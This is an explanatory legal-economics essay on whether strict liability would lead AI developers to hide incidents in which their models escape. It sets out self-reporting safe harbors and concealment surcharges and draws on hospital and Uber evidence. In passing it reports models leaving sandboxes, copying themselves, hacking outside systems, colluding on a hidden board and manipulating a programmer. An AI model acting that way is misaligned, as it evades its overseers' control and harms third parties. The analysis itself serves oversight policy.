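# Would strict liability lead AI developers to hide escape incidents? Concealment incentives and self-reporting safe harbors

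## Escape incidents, strict liability and safe harbors explained

In an escape incident, an artificial intelligence (AI) model acts outside the environment or limits that its operator set, by reaching outside systems, moving its weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model) or copying itself. The company that built the model is usually the first to learn of the incident, and sometimes the only one. It must then decide whether to tell a regulator, the owners of any computers the model entered, or the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies largely make that choice themselves and that no US federal law clearly requires a report.

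If the law makes developers pay for the damage their models do, they have a financial reason to build better containment. They also have a reason to keep quiet about a failure nobody else has noticed, because they could have to pay if they admit it. This problem existed before AI. Competition authorities, aviation regulators and environmental agencies all promise some protection to those who report themselves, and lawyers call such a promise a safe harbor.

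### What counts as an escape incident

Many current AI models work as agents that run code, open web pages and send messages as well as answer questions. Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model had escaped its sandbox. According to KQED, the sandbox's only path to the open internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

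Getting past such a wall is a breakout. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out from breaking in, which means gaining unauthorized access to someone else's computer. An agent can do both in one run, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they left a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When the weights leave the developer's systems, the problem is different because whoever holds them can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't shut it down. The files can also sit unused for months, so the harm may come long after the incident, through someone the developer has never heard of.

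An unauthorized replication occurs when the model itself starts running copies that nobody approved. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a demanding standard for self-replication, requiring the agent to deploy a complete, working replica, with its weights, application code and runtime software, on other machines without human supervision. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, showed in a laboratory that current models can copy a model onto other machines. There is less public evidence from outside the laboratory. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, collected 22 public incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 and labeled none of them as self-copying.

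A near miss is an event that could have become an escape incident, or could have caused harm, but did not. The law firm Bristows gives the example of a guardrail that stops an agent before it acts. An event can also be an escape incident and a near miss at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a model under test by the British government's AI Security Institute created online profiles and used them to press a human programmer to approve malicious code. The programmer did not approve it. This was an escape incident because the model had already acted on the outside world, but the attack it attempted was only a near miss.

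Near misses matter because the number of successful escapes is weak evidence of how often models try. Bouke treats the chance of an escape at any step as the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds multiplied by the chance that the environment fails to block it. To use invented figures, if an agent makes such an attempt at one step in 100 and the boundary fails one time in 50, escapes occur at one step in 5,000, with 49 blocked attempts for each escape. The incident reports Bouke read didn't count blocked attempts, so both factors are unknown.

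An escape incident is not necessarily what many commentators call loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whereas an operator may end an escape within minutes. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that talk of lost control makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from liability. The same objection could be made to "escape", but the definition of escape above covers only where a model acted and leaves open who was at fault.

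### A running case, and who could find out

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer reads the logs of a test that ended two weeks ago and finds that the model left its sandbox and started copies of itself on rented servers. Some of the copies may still be running. Nobody has complained, and nobody outside the company knows about the escape.

The developer has an advantage because those logs tie the copies to a particular model and test, and outsiders seldom have evidence that does so. Anthropic had the same advantage in 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its model Claude had compromised other organizations' real systems, according to McKerchar of the security firm Sophos.

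Others may hold a piece of the story:

- **The testing vendor.** Developers hire outside firms to run some evaluations, and such a firm may see the test traffic before its client does. Meta learned of its own incident from a testing partner, according to Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*.
- **The cloud provider.** It can see an account, a payment and heavy use of its machines. From the outside, an unapproved copy of a model may look like any other paying customer's program. In the OpenAI case the models also reached customer environments on other AI infrastructure services, as ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes, so the companies behind those services were possible witnesses too.
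- **The victim.** Someone whose system a copy attacks will often notice the attack without knowing its source. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, as Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports. In the running case there is no victim yet, or none who has noticed.
- **An employee.** The engineer knows everything the company knows, and can go to a regulator or a journalist if the company stays silent.

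The detection probability is the chance that outsiders trace an unreported incident to the firm responsible. Somebody must notice that something is wrong, and somebody must then connect it to the developer. When Hugging Face called the police, it had noticed a problem but had not yet connected it to the developer. Researchers are trying to make detection more likely, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) sets out ways to detect loss of control from public data. In the paper's hypothetical case, several copies of a system are already operating outside the laboratory by the time researchers there notice unusual resource use and try to isolate it, which suggests that the warning could come late even inside a laboratory.

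Even when a developer is the first to learn of an incident, it may learn late. OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that models under test had begun to collude on a hidden message board, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

### Strict liability and negligence

Suppose a copy of the model later damages a hospital's records and the hospital sues. What it must prove depends on the liability rule.

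Under negligence, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist owes compensation if she was speeding, but not if she was driving with reasonable care. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took all reasonable care. LawShelf's *Tort Law* gives the example of a wild animal that escapes and does damage, which its owner must pay for however secure the cage was.

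American courts reserve strict liability for a narrow set of activities. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) describes the test they generally apply. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Shavell thinks the second condition should be dropped. Even without it, the physical harm requirement could be an obstacle in the running case, because copies of a model on rented servers may do purely financial damage. Strict liability for escape incidents might therefore require a statute.

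Shavell also explains why the choice of rule changes behavior. A construction firm with an old crane might buy a safer one under strict liability, because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence it might keep the old crane, because an injured person would struggle to prove that reasonable care required a new one. The hospital would face the same difficulty under negligence. It would have to show that a reasonable developer would have closed the gap in the sandbox that the model went through, and most of the evidence for that is in the developer's files.

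Under strict liability, the hospital doesn't have to prove that the developer was negligent. It still has to prove that this developer's model did the damage, and if the copies carry no obvious mark of origin, the best proof is again in the developer's logs. A developer that nobody can identify therefore pays nothing under either negligence or strict liability, but strict liability increases the amount it saves by staying unidentified.

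### Four promises under one name

Self-reporting means telling an authority about one's own violation or incident before the authority finds it. A safe harbor is a legal promise that a firm meeting stated conditions will be spared some penalty, claim or use of evidence. The term covers at least four promises, which would affect the developer in the running case quite differently.

| Promise | What the developer gains by reporting | What it still faces |
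|---|---|---|
| Lower fine | The regulator reduces or cancels its penalty | Criminal charges, bad publicity, claims from victims |
| Immunity from prosecution | Prosecutors bring no criminal charges against the firm, and perhaps none against its staff | Civil fines, claims from victims |
| Secrecy for the report | The agency keeps the report, or the name of the firm, from the public | Any penalty or claim that rests on other evidence |
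| Relief from damages claims | Victims can recover less from the firm, or nothing | Fines and criminal charges |

Leniency is a reduced or cancelled penalty in return for self-reporting. When it is granted, the public loses some revenue and some deterrence. Relief from damages is a more serious concession because the money belongs to somebody else. If the hospital cannot sue, it bears the loss.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity. A related rule, the audit privilege, keeps a firm's own compliance review from being used as evidence against it. It might keep the engineer's written analysis of the test out of court, but it would not necessarily protect the raw logs, which existed before anyone began a review.

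A reporting scheme can offer confidentiality without a safe harbor, though people often confuse the two. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, proposed a scheme for sharing reports of incidents and certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would file a confidential first report within four business days, but that the scheme has no formal safe harbor. Members would also have to notify affected organizations as soon as possible, so a developer would alert potential plaintiffs even though its first report was confidential.

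The protection a firm needs depends on which consequences of reporting it fears. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warned that firms will share less if they expect regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Leniency addresses the first concern and secrecy partly addresses the second, but neither stops a victim from suing. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the protection it argues for. The concern is still plausible, and Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine industries, share it. They argue that a voluntary system in which firms report to a regulator will not work if the prospect of fines deters firms from reporting.

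### Silence, delay and unread logs

The developer in the running case could fail the public in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

After an escape, the company could shut down the copies it can find, fix the sandbox and tell nobody. If it has missed a copy, no cloud provider will know to look for that copy. Lawmakers can make silence more expensive with a concealment surcharge, which is an extra penalty or extra damages that a firm owes because it knew of an incident and did not report it.

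Late reporting is harder to judge. Fischer and Presta describe delays of one month and nearly two months in cases from 2026. In the longer one, the company spoke only after a newspaper asked for comment. During such delays, copies can keep running, and victims don't know to check their systems for an intruder. But developers need time to learn what happened, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines assuming a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. A short first notice followed by a fuller report eases this conflict. After one of its agents breached an Australian government portal, OpenAI said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

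The developer could also never investigate. If the engineer does not open the logs, the company can truthfully say that it knows of no escape, and a concealment surcharge does not apply because it covers only firms that knew. Evidence of the escape may still be available to anyone who looks. The evaluation group METR keeps a list of incidents involving AI agents, and no agent in those incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased its traces, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Anthropic's review found a compromise from April 2026, but the company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July.

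Does heavier liability make developers more likely to stay silent about escapes, delay reporting them or leave the logs unread? If so, can protecting developers who report escapes undo that effect without removing the liability that gives them a reason to contain their models?

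## When a firm gains by keeping an escape secret

The argument that heavier liability makes developers hide escapes has four premises:

1. The developer knows about the escape before anyone else does.
2. Reporting it raises the amount the developer expects to pay.
3. The developer can keep it hidden.
4. The penalty for hiding it is too small, given the chance that nobody will ever find out.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A developer has no secret to keep once a hospital knows whose model damaged its records, and a developer that could easily hide an escape will still report it if the penalty for silence is heavy enough. Economists worked out in the 1990s how heavy that penalty has to be. The evidence on whether the premises hold in practice comes mostly from hospitals and data breaches, because the AI incidents of 2026 are too recent to show the consequences of years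 of silence.

### What a firm should pay for reporting itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts with a person who can do something that benefits him and harms others. An authority checks people at random and fines those who did it. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and the authority checks one person in ten. The expected fine is $100, so a person commits the act only if it is worth at least $100 to him.

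Now the authority lets anyone who admits the act pay a smaller, certain sum without being checked. If the sum is $100 or less, a person who has committed the act does at least as well by admitting it. If it is exactly $100, the act costs the same as before, so deterrence does not change. But the authority saves the cost of checking people who have confessed, and they pay a known amount instead of facing a gamble, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

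In general, if someone who stays silent is caught with probability p and then pays a penalty s, someone who reports should pay p × s. The discount for reporting is therefore s × (1 − p), which is larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the reduction should be large for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and small once they have built a case. By that logic, the developer in the running case should get a large discount if it reports while only its engineer has read the logs, and a much smaller one if it waits until a victim has called the police and investigators are close to identifying the model.

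A developer decides how much to spend on containment but doesn't decide whether its model escapes. The result still applies, because Kaplow and Shavell's analysis also covers a firm that takes precautions against discharging a pollutant and reports any discharge that occurs.

Ordinary damages law offers no discount for reporting. Under strict liability, a developer owes the full harm its model has done whether it reports the escape or outsiders discover it. Full damages are the right amount when the developer is certain to pay them, but they may be far more than p × s, the expected penalty for staying silent, when it could hide the escape and probably never pay. Kaplow and Shavell saw the same problem in public enforcement, where they thought the reduction for admitting a violation was often modest even when violators had a good chance of escaping punishment.

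They give two other reasons why people fail to report. Some underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or don't realize that they have done anything wrong. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A regulator that offers every developer the same discount will have trouble getting this second group to report, because it has to base the discount on a typical detection probability. A developer whose escape left few traces outside its own logs will know that its probability is lower, and will keep quiet.

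### The running case with invented figures

Suppose the developer reports the escape now. Cloud providers find and shut down the remaining copies, and the harm stops at $50 million, all of which the developer must pay. Fines and damage to its reputation cost it another $20 million, so reporting costs $70 million in total.

If the developer stays silent, the copies keep running and the harm grows to $300 million. There is a 0.1 chance that outsiders trace the copies to the developer, in which case it pays for all the harm. The expected cost of silence is therefore 0.1 × $300 million, or $30 million. The developer saves $40 million on average by saying nothing, and other people suffer an extra $250 million of harm.

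A concealment surcharge could remove the saving. It would have to make the expected cost of silence equal to the cost of reporting:

0.1 × ($300 million + surcharge) = $70 million

The surcharge is $400 million, so a developer caught by outsiders would owe $700 million in total, ten times what it would have paid if it had reported the escape. The example leaves out the fines and lost customers that would also follow exposure, which would provide some of the same deterrence as the surcharge.

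The developer's choice depends heavily on the probability of detection. If it is 0.25, silence has an expected cost of $75 million, and the developer reports even without a surcharge. Silence and reporting cost the same at a probability of about 0.23, which is $70 million divided by $300 million.

### When heavier damages encourage reporting

So far the developer pays for all the harm it can be shown to have done. To see what heavier liability does, let that share vary. The developer might pay for half the harm on average if victims win only half their lawsuits, as they might under negligence. It would pay for all of it under strict liability, and for twice the harm if courts doubled the damages. The developer reports if

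share × early harm + other costs ≤ p × (share × later harm + surcharge)

Early harm is the harm it pays for if it reports now, and later harm is the total if it does not. Moving the terms that contain the share to one side gives

share × (early harm − p × later harm) + other costs ≤ p × surcharge

The share now appears once, and its effect depends on the sign of the bracket. If early harm is greater than the detection probability times later harm, the bracket is positive and heavier damages push the developer towards hiding. If early harm is less than that product, heavier damages push the developer towards reporting. With early harm of $50 million and later harm of $300 million, heavier damages encourage hiding when the detection probability is below one in six and reporting when it is above.

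The table gives the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, with no surcharge.

| Detection probability | Developer pays for half the harm | Developer pays for all the harm | Developer pays for twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Report 45, hide 15 | Report 70, hide 30 | Report 120, hide 60 |
| 0.2 | Report 45, hide 30 | Report 70, hide 60 | Report 120, hide 120 |
| 0.25 | Report 45, hide 37.5 | Report 70, hide 75 | Report 120, hide 150 |

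At a probability of 0.1, the saving from silence grows from $30 million to $40 million and then $60 million as damages rise. Critics of strict liability have this effect in mind. At 0.25, a developer hides the escape if it pays for half the harm but reports if it pays for all of it, so a change from negligence to strict liability would lead this developer to report. At 0.2, heavier damages reduce the saving from silence, but only doubled damages eliminate it.

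How much the harm grows matters as much as the chance of detection. If a model steals a file of customer data and all the damage follows at once, reporting early doesn't reduce the harm. Because detection isn't certain, the developer expects to pay less in damages by staying silent, and heavier damages widen that gap. But if escaped copies keep attacking new systems, early notice saves the developer a large bill that it might otherwise have to pay. A near miss that can cause no later harm leads to no damages whether or not the developer reports it. The developer will therefore stay silent if reporting would bring a fine or hurt its reputation, and lighter liability wouldn't change that.

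The condition assumes that victims recover the same share of their losses whether or not the developer reports. Courts might treat a developer that hid an escape more harshly, which would work like a surcharge. A report might also give victims evidence of carelessness that they could not have found themselves. In a negligence case, that would raise the share that victims recover from developers that report, and so make silence more attractive. This evidence matters less under strict liability, because victims do not have to prove carelessness.

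### Cleaning up and covering up

Most of the harm in the example happens after the developer could have reported. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to the economic model and found that it strengthens the case for self-reporting. In his model, a firm that does not report cleans up only if the authority catches it. Kaplow and Shavell briefly mention the same benefit, giving the example of a toxic spill that people can contain if they learn of it early.

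A developer that stays silent has some reason to clean up, because it may have to pay for the harm later. But if the chance of detection is 10%, it expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, so it would spend at most $25 million to prevent $250 million of harm. It also can't ask cloud providers to search for copies of its model without telling them why.

Partial clean-up makes silence cheaper. Suppose the developer quietly spends $5 million and holds the harm to $100 million. Silence then costs it $15 million, including the clean-up, compared with $30 million if it had done nothing. The surcharge needed to make it report rises to $550 million. The copies do less harm than if the developer had done nothing, but $50 million more than if it had reported.

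In a 2001 paper, Innes considered firms that spend money to avoid being caught. Self-reporting also saves that money. Such spending can undermine a large surcharge. With the $400 million surcharge, exposure costs the developer $700 million, so halving the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.05 is worth $35 million. If the developer can do that for $10 million by deleting logs and paying people to keep quiet, silence has an expected cost of $45 million and is again cheaper than reporting. The surcharge would have to be $900 million to prevent this. Unlike raising the surcharge, making reporting cheaper does not give the developer more reason to spend money on concealment.

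### A developer that cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has assets of only $200 million. It can't lose more than that, so with a detection probability of 0.1, staying silent has an expected cost of at most $20 million, while reporting costs $70 million. No surcharge can make reporting cheaper than silence, because the developer would go bankrupt before paying it. For a surcharge to work, the developer would need assets of at least $700 million, or the detection probability would have to be at least 0.35.

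Kaplow and Shavell build this limit into their model by capping the penalty at the violator's wealth. Their rule would then set the price of reporting at 0.1 × $200 million, or $20 million. In the running case, fines and reputational damage alone add up to $20 million, so the developer would report only if it owed its victims nothing.

A start-up or an outside testing firm is more likely to be in this position than one of the largest developers, though the damage from an escape could exceed any company's assets. The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to clean up, because the developer pays nothing for harm beyond $200 million.

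Prison does not have the same limit. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening to imprison people who fail to report makes self-reporting work better, even where prison would otherwise cost society too much to use. If the threat works, people report and nobody goes to prison. For a company, the threat would have to fall on individuals, and whoever decides to hide an escape may fear a personal conviction more than a fine on the firm.

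### Who knows first, and how long a secret can last

The AI incidents of 2026 only partly support the premise that the developer knows first, as the Meta and Hugging Face cases show. More often, the developer is the only one who knows whose model did the damage, and that may be enough for the concealment argument. The premise also fails when a developer never studies its logs, and liability can affect whether it studies them.

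The detection probability covers the whole period in which a victim could still bring a claim, so even a small annual risk adds up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance each year that an employee talks, an investigator finds a link or a new executive asks questions. The chance of exposure is then 19 percent over two years, 27 percent over three and 41 percent over five. In the running case, reporting becomes less expensive than silence once the chance of exposure passes about 23 percent, so a company that looked three years ahead would report, but a manager who expected to leave within two years might not.

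An escape is also easier to hide when few people know about it. In the running case, the engineer and a few colleagues might be the only ones who know, and there is no outside hacker to pay off. But the copies on rented servers may still be running, and the developer doesn't control what they do. An attack by one of them could give investigators new traces at any time.

Nobody can estimate the detection probability from hidden escapes that later came to light, because the number that stayed hidden is unknown. The figure of 0.1 could therefore be far too high or too low, and a regulator setting a surcharge would have the same problem.

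### Does admitting an error cost more? The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have long faced a similar choice. A doctor may know that a mistake caused a patient's injury when the patient does not, and telling the patient could invite a lawsuit. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority sets the penalty for those who report, but a hospital can't know in advance what patients and courts will make it pay. Researchers have measured what happened to hospitals that chose to admit their errors.

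In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its own investigation found that it was at fault. It continued to fight claims when it found no error. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007 and compared the periods before and after the program:

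- New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters.
- Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 encounters.
- The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.
- Total liability costs, measured against operating revenue, fell by 59 percent.

The average cost of a lawsuit also fell, from about $406,000 to $228,000. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that disclosure must raise a hospital's costs. They don't prove that disclosure lowered costs, because the study had no comparison hospital. A 1994 malpractice reform in Michigan had capped some damages, and claims were falling across the state in the later part of the period. The hospital's actuaries had expected a stable rate of claims, and its costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 percent below their forecast, but a comparison with a forecast is much weaker evidence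 than a comparison with a control group.

A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four hospitals that adopted programs like Michigan's with matched hospitals that did not. Some of the four saw better trends in new claims and legal defense costs, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and none saw its liability trends worsen. This suggests that the program explains only part of Michigan's large fall in costs. It supports the more modest conclusion that a hospital can admit errors and offer money without paying more overall.

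Disclosing a medical incident can cost a hospital little because many incidents give the patient no claim to compensation. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 91 percent of the events in a disclosure program did not meet its criteria for compensation. Only 5 percent led to malpractice claims or lawsuits, and the median payment was $75,000.

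Laws that only protect apologies have done worse. Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia bar a doctor's apology from evidence at trial, in the hope that patients who receive one will be less likely to sue. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested these laws with eight years of claims data from a national malpractice insurer, covering 90 percent of US physicians in one specialty.

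Apology laws had no substantial effect for doctors who regularly perform surgery, but they made matters worse for other doctors. Claims against nonsurgeons were no more frequent in states with apology laws, but they were 46 percent more likely to become lawsuits, and average payouts more than doubled, according to a Newswise summary of the research. The data covered about 9,000 doctors, of whom about 4 percent faced a claim, so the estimates rest on a few hundred cases. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael 2020) found a similar pattern in insurance prices, with apology laws raising doctors' premiums by 10 to 16 percent.

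McMichael and his co-authors think the difference between the two groups of doctors comes from what patients already know. A patient who finds that a surgeon left a sponge inside her can see that something went wrong. A patient whose illness gets worse after a missed symptom may blame bad luck until the doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows there is something to sue over and can look for other evidence.

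The law firm BLG's summary, *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), gives two other explanations. Many of the statutes protect only expressions of sympathy, so doctors can't safely explain what happened, and the laws don't provide the training that hospital programs give their staff. Seidmann and Frones's *Why Have Apology Laws Failed?* (2025) offers a bargaining theory. If the law removes the legal risk of apologizing, any defendant will apologize, and patients can no longer learn from an apology how the defendant will behave. Patients who might have dropped their claims after a legally risky apology then continue them.

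The victim of an AI escape is more like the patient with the missed symptom. If a copy of the model damages a hospital's records, the hospital may blame a criminal gang or a software fault until the developer comes forward. If a rule only kept the developer's report out of court, the hospital would know whom to sue and could still do so with other evidence. On this point, the apology study supports the premise that reporting raises what the developer expects to pay.

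The Michigan results could apply to an escape whose victims have already noticed it and are likely to find the source. Prompt payment might then save both sides a long lawsuit. The results are weaker evidence about an escape that nobody has noticed. Michigan's total costs combine errors that patients would have discovered anyway with errors that would have stayed secret, and Kachalia and colleagues could not separate claims that began with the hospital's disclosure from claims that patients started themselves. Savings on the first kind of error may have offset the cost of disclosing the second, but a developer with one undiscovered escape has no pending lawsuits to save money on.

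A hospital also treats many patients every year and benefits from a reputation for honesty. The victims of an escape may be companies with no previous connection to the developer, and their lawyers may care little about candor if they think they can win more in court.

Michigan's staff, at least, did not become more secretive. They reported 2,660 incidents internally in fiscal year 2001 and 15,650 in 2008, even though the hospital had linked these reports directly to its disclosure program. The increase began before the program, so disclosure may not have caused it, but fear of disclosure did not stop it.

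### What happened when Uber hid a breach

The ride-hailing company Uber hid a large data breach for about a year. The case gives some idea of the penalties companies and their managers have faced for concealment.

According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), a hacker found one of Uber's login keys in public code in 2014 and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, began investigating the company's security. Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had entered the same storage system in much the same way and taken records on about 57 million users and drivers.

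Sullivan and a group of employees tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign nondisclosure agreements. They treated the payment as a reward under Uber's bug bounty program, which pays outside researchers for finding security flaws. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (2023), Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". He also hid the breach from the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC. In 2017, a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

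Uber paid $148 million, about $2.60 for each stolen record, to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. It also agreed with the FTC to run a privacy program for 20 years. The $148 million covered claims over the breach as a whole, so it doesn't show how much more Uber paid for hiding it. But after the FTC learned that Uber had hidden the breach, it withdrew its acceptance of an earlier agreement with the company and imposed further reporting duties.

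Federal prosecutors did not charge Uber. *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* (2022), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, lists among the reasons the new managers' prompt investigation and disclosure and Uber's cooperation in the case against Sullivan. The decision reduced the company's penalty for concealing the breach, but it also gave new managers a reason to disclose what their predecessors had hidden. An executive who hides an escape has to consider that a successor may gain by revealing it.

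The criminal penalty fell on Sullivan. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing a federal proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. The obstruction charge alone carried up to five years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, half of what Uber had paid the hackers.

Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the nondisclosure agreements had turned the hackers' intrusion into authorized research. The Ninth Circuit rejected this, holding that Uber could not make an illegal intrusion legal by approving it afterwards. It upheld the convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November when it refused to rehear the case. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in its *Order List* (2026) of June 29, which left the convictions in place.

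Sullivan's sentence may understate the deterrent, because a felony conviction can end a career and the case occupied him for years. But such prosecutions are rare. *Uber Data Breach Results in Corporate Cooperation and Executive Conviction* (2022), by the law firm Sidley, describes him as apparently the first executive to face criminal charges over his response to a data breach. A senior Justice Department official later called the conviction an "outlier", according to Compliance Week (2022). An executive deciding whether to hide an AI escape could reasonably consider prosecution quite unlikely, even after allowing for the chance that the escape becomes public.

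The same charges also might not apply to a concealed escape. The obstruction charge depended on a pending federal investigation, in which the FTC had asked Uber in writing about unauthorized access to personal information. Nobody in Sullivan's appeal disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach, and the appeals court relied on that duty in upholding his obstruction conviction. The other charge required someone else to have already committed a felony, as the hackers had.

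In the running case, no agency is investigating the developer, and the intruder is the developer's own model rather than a human hacker. It is doubtful that a court would treat the model's actions as a felony committed by someone else, so staying silent might not be a crime under the laws under which Sullivan was convicted. But if a federal agency had already opened an inquiry into the developer's containment, an executive who deliberately hid the escape from that inquiry could face the same obstruction charge as Sullivan.

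## How strict liability and negligence discourage investigation

In the running example, the developer knows about the escape only because an engineer opened the logs of a finished test. Strict liability gives a developer a reason not to read such logs, but so does negligence, the rule most US courts would apply to an escape today.

### The law on escapes today

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) described a hypothetical escape in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm gets through a flaw in the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought the company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. Two years later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks, according to the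 Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026).

Tort law lets people sue those who injured them without having a contract with them, so the hospital in the running case could sue a developer it had never dealt with. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If other developers read their test logs within a day, a developer that left its own unread for two weeks would find it hard to defend the delay as reasonable.

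They thought a court could conceivably add frontier AI development to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability, though courts are reluctant to extend that list. Courts also usually decline to impose strict liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Copies of an escaped model on rented servers have left the developer's control, but nobody sold them, so a court would have to decide whether this rule protects the developer.

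Products liability, a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules for defective products, is another possibility. But it does not cover a model that escapes from a test inside the company, as Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* (2026). That leaves negligence, which he defends as the best general rule for AI developers. He would still change it in two ways:

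- Developers would owe a duty of care over economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would help victims if the escaped copies did purely financial damage.
- A victim could take a case to a jury without separate evidence of carelessness if the model did something that closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, seems a poor fit for copies that break into other people's machines. It is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue, but its hacking offenses generally apply only to someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization, or who knowingly sends harmful code and intentionally causes damage. The developer in the running case started a test and didn't intend its model to enter anyone's server. The model may have aimed to do so, but a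 court can't convict it and the hospital can't sue it, because it is not a person. The act also bars victims from suing under it for negligent software design, which is close to what the hospital would allege.

The intent requirement may even give developers a reason not to investigate. If the engineer tells managers that copies are attacking other systems and the managers leave the copies running, a prosecutor could at least argue that the managers intended what followed. That argument is much harder to make if nobody has read the logs.

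### Two proposals for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If he runs someone over in a large car, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, he expects a court to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, when the more important question may be whether it should have trained a model it did not understand.

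Under strict liability, the developer would have to weigh that risk itself. Weil thinks this is the right incentive as long as AI safety is an unsolved technical problem and developers know more about their models than regulators do.

Weil would add punitive damages when a model does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The developer would then pay for the larger risk as well. Weil calls these cases near misses, although they involve real harm and a victim who can sue. He estimates that if 1,000 near misses occurred for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten per catastrophe, the damages probably could not make developers take the most extreme risks seriously.

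A court would need to estimate how much worse the accident could have been. After an escape, the best evidence would be in the logs, which might show which systems the copies tried to enter and how close they came to succeeding. The developer's engineers would need to analyze those logs to prevent another escape, but their analysis could also greatly increase the damages the company has to pay.

Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that a developer can't be held liable in negligence for dangerous behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the developer careless for going ahead at all. In a 2014 Pennsylvania case, for example, the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is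 too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case about a model's misaligned behavior in which an AI developer defended itself by calling the behavior unpredictable. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions.

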